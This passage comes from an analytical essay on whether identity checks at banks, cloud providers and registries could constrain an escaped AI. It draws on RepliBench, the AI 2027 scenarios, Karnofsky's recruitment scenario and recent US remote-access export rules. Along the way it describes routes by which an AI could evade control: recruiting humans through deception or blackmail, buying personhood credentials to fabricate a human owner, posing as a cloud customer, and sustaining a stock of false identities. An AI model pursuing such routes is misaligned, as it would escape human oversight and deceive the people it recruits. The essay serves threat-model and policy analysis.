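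No bank or registry would have a reason to intervene in either case. The controls that matter are internal, such as who can start a program and who reads the logs. An organisation can stop its own agents directly, as Reid and colleagues note, but only if its staff notice a problem and its managers are willing to act.

If the committee in *AI 2027* had voted the other way, Agent-4 might have lost its position and had to look for servers and money elsewhere. Identity checks would then have mattered much more, so their value against a dangerous AI depends partly on whether its developer has stopped giving it these resources.

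### How many identities count as "at scale"

The third premise has had some direct testing. In 2025 Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute published RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks that an AI might have to complete to copy itself and survive. The tasks cover getting resources, stealing the model's own files, installing copies on other computers and keeping them running. None of the five models tested was a credible threat, but they succeeded at many of the components. For example, they could rent cloud servers but struggled with know-your-customer (KYC) checks. Those models are now well over a year old, and the researchers described progress at the time as rapid.

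How much an AI needs to act as a person depends on what it is trying to do. An AI that needs only one cloud account and one bank account does not have to pass as a person at scale.

In *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, Hu and Fangting (2026) imagine what happens when a rule requires a human for every agent. The paper is openly fictional and describes an Ethereum standard dated 2035. They ran the scenario as a six-stage game, using language models to help play both the rule-makers and the attackers.

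An agent earns money through its own cryptocurrency wallet and keeps running after its owner dies. Rule-makers therefore require each agent to have a verified human owner and a named heir. The agent buys personhood credentials, hires people to complete biometric enrolment, and uses the results to create a false human identity, which it names as its heir. The registry then lists the agent as compliant, although its verified owner does not exist.

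Hu and Fangting conclude that the contest has no natural end, because every new right attached to a verified identity makes a false one more valuable. New rights do have that effect, but a stricter check can also make a false identity more expensive to produce. Suppose one costs $100 to produce and is worth $500. If a reform raises its value to $1,000 and its cost to $2,000, producing it is no longer profitable. The paper doesn't estimate the value or the cost of a false identity, so it shows how the rule could fail but not that it would.

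### Help from people

The most obvious alternative to passing as a person is to pay or persuade humans to act for the AI. Karnofsky suggests that AIs could recruit people by deceiving them, blackmailing them or sincerely promising to treat them well once the AIs are in charge. The AIs would give the recruits valuable inventions or instructions for making money, and the recruits would then rent servers and buy property in their own names. The authorities might find this AI headquarters very hard to detect because it would officially belong to humans.

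The essay also considers a world in which humans run few AIs. In this scenario, a single AI breaks into enough servers to make some copies of itself, recruits a few people and starts earning money. From the outside, this might look like a group of humans renting computers to trade shares. For some purposes, the AI could pose as a customer instead of using recruits, since cloud companies generally don't ask customers to appear in person. It could sign agreements digitally and pay by bank transfer or cryptocurrency.

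Karnofsky calls these details speculative, and the essay gives no estimate of how many people would agree to help or stay quiet. The Americans who helped the North Korean workers are better evidence that a remote operator can find such people, often for little money. But those operators had a state's support and could sometimes meet their helpers.

Other substitutes replace only part of what a person provides. Hu and Fangting point to Spore.fun, a project launched in 2024 in which AI agents hold their own wallets and issue tokens to pay for their computing. This gives an agent money without a bank account, but it doesn't give the agent a lease on a building. A company could sign the lease, and Hoel and Aguirre's "machine corporations" would go further by running thousands of companies with no responsible human. Each of these can replace a person for some purposes, so the fourth premise is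 the hardest to defend as stated.

### The case for checks that do not stop everything

A defender of identity checks can accept all this and still argue that an AI would be better off without the checks. A failed application wastes time, and a successful one leaves a name, a face image or an address on file. People the AI recruits could become witnesses. The bank or company can also freeze the account later.

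Waiting could hold an AI back more than it would a person. The copies of Agent-4 in *AI 2027* think about 50 times as fast as a person, so the group does roughly a year of work every week. A two-week wait for an appointment at a bank branch would equal about two years of the group's work. But the AI could apply to many banks at once and work on something else while it waits. Delay helps defenders only if they are already looking for the AI or are using the time to prepare.

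The more people an operation recruits, the more likely one of them is to report it. If each recruit has an independent 2% chance of going to the police, the chance that at least one does so is about 6% with three recruits and about 64% with 50 (1 − 0.98^50). The true rate might be far lower than 2%, because recruits who believe they work for an ordinary foreign company have little to report. Police would also have to take the report seriously.

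Records help most after investigators discover one account, because they can then search for others that share its phone number, delivery address or source of funds. One mistake may expose dozens of identities. Even in Hu and Fangting's scenario, where nobody can delete the agent, stablecoin issuers can freeze its money and websites can refuse to deal with it.

Even a small risk of discovery may deter an AI. Agent-5 does not attempt a coup in 2027 because humans could probably still switch it off, and it breaks rules only when it is extremely sure it won't get caught. An AI that cautious might avoid buying false identities. In the story, though, Agent-5 has the better option of continuing to advise the people in charge.

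### Identifying the customers of computing providers

An escaped AI would need computing power before almost anything else. American cloud companies seem to have no general duty to identify their customers, though banks have had one for decades.

In January 2024 the Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* would have required these companies to run customer identification programmes similar to those of banks. The programmes would have covered any individual or entity that contracts for an account, but companies would have had to verify the identities of foreign customers only. A synthetic identity with an Ohio address might therefore have received less scrutiny than a real person in Canada. The rule was not final by March 2025, and there is no sign that the department has completed it since.

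Congress has focused on China's access to American chips. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026. According to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, the bill would let the government extend export controls to remote use of American technology that could seriously threaten national security. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, argues that closing the remote-access gap requires know-your-customer (KYC) controls at cloud providers. The bill was still moving through Congress at the end of July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026). A separate House bill drafted in January would tell the Commerce Department to make cloud companies verify their foreign customers.

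The executive branch acted without waiting for either bill. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, had held since 2009 that renting out computing power is not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. In November, BIS (2026) issued a rule meant to stop buyers from avoiding chip restrictions by renting capacity in third countries. It took effect on 19 November.

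Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed, or about 760 Nvidia H100 chips. Facilities that share work over a network count together, and the location of the customer's ultimate parent company counts as well as the customer's own. Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

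Operators will have to learn more about their large corporate customers, and some may discover that a customer is not what it claimed to be. But the rule concerns where a company has its headquarters and does not require proof that a human controls the account. An AI that rented 50 chips through a small American company would also fall far below the threshold.

A broader identification rule would have the same weaknesses as KYC at banks, since a recruited human could pass the check. It could still be more useful against an AI than most such rules, because an AI on rented servers has to keep paying and the provider can switch it off. If the provider knew which accounts belonged to one customer, it could stop every copy of the AI running under those accounts at once. None of this would work against an AI on stolen servers or on computers that a recruit had bought and kept at home.

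### How many identities an operator can keep

An illustrative model shows why it matters what happens after an account opens. Suppose an AI gains a new identities each month and loses a fraction h of those it holds, because a bank closes an account or a recruit backs out. If it holds S identities, it loses h·S a month. The stock stops changing when losses equal gains:

h·S = a, so S = a/h

If each month the AI gains 20 identities and loses a quarter of those it holds, its total levels off at 20/0.25 = 80. Starting from none, it would have about 46 after three months and 77 after a year.

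Stricter checks at enrolment lower a, and closer monitoring afterwards raises h. Halving a or doubling h gives the same final stock of 40, but monitoring gets there faster because it also removes identities that the AI already has:

| Months after the change | Stock if a falls from 20 to 10 | Stock if h rises from 25% to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 80 |
| 1 | 70 | 60 |
| 2 | 63 | 50 |
| 3 | 57 | 45 |
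| Eventually | 40 | 40 |

The numbers are invented, and doubling h may be harder than halving a. Monitoring also harms honest customers, because a bank that closes suspicious accounts faster will close more genuine ones by mistake.

The result changes if identities help to pay for more identities. Suppose each one earns enough to add g new identities a month, on top of the 20 from elsewhere. The stock then settles at

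S = a/(h − g)

as long as g is smaller than h. With g at 15% and h at 25%, it settles at 200 instead of 80. If g is equal to or greater than h, the stock keeps growing until something else limits it, such as a shortage of willing recruits. In that case a stricter check at enrolment helps only if it also lowers g, by making each new identity more expensive. Defenders otherwise have to remove identities faster than those identities can finance their replacements.

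Actual losses would also be less regular than in the model. An AI might lose no identities for a year and then 40 in one day, when police search the home of the person who supplied them. Such a loss could shut down even an AI that holds many identities on average, if it could no longer pay for its servers that week.

### Where a human has to be visible

How much an AI needs a human also depends on what it is trying to get. The table compares the usual position in the United States and Europe.

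| What the AI wants | Human needed at the start | Human needed later |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptocurrency wallet | None | None, until someone converts the money |
| Bank account | A named person, often with a document and selfie | Seldom, unless the bank becomes suspicious |
| Ordinary contract | Usually none | Someone to sue if there is a dispute |
| Contract that needs a notary | A person on video or in the room | Seldom |
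| Company | A verified director in the United Kingdom, but little more than a contact in Delaware | A name on filings and bank records |
| Public office | An eligible citizen whom voters or officials choose | The same person, in public, throughout the term |

The checks in the first few rows offer little protection against an AI with a few helpers. One person could open an account and register a company in an afternoon, and might not face another check for years. A notarised sale requires another appearance, but the buyer can follow an AI's instructions about the property from then on.

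Public office is much harder to obtain by impersonation. Colleagues, journalists and voters see the official repeatedly, and an invented candidate would have no school friends or former employers. An AI could still exercise much of an office's power through a real official who followed its advice, as Victor Miller promised to do in Cheyenne and as senior officials do in *AI 2027*. An official like this would pass an identity check, because they would be who they claimed to be. Voters could remove the official at the next election if they knew and cared who was making the decisions.
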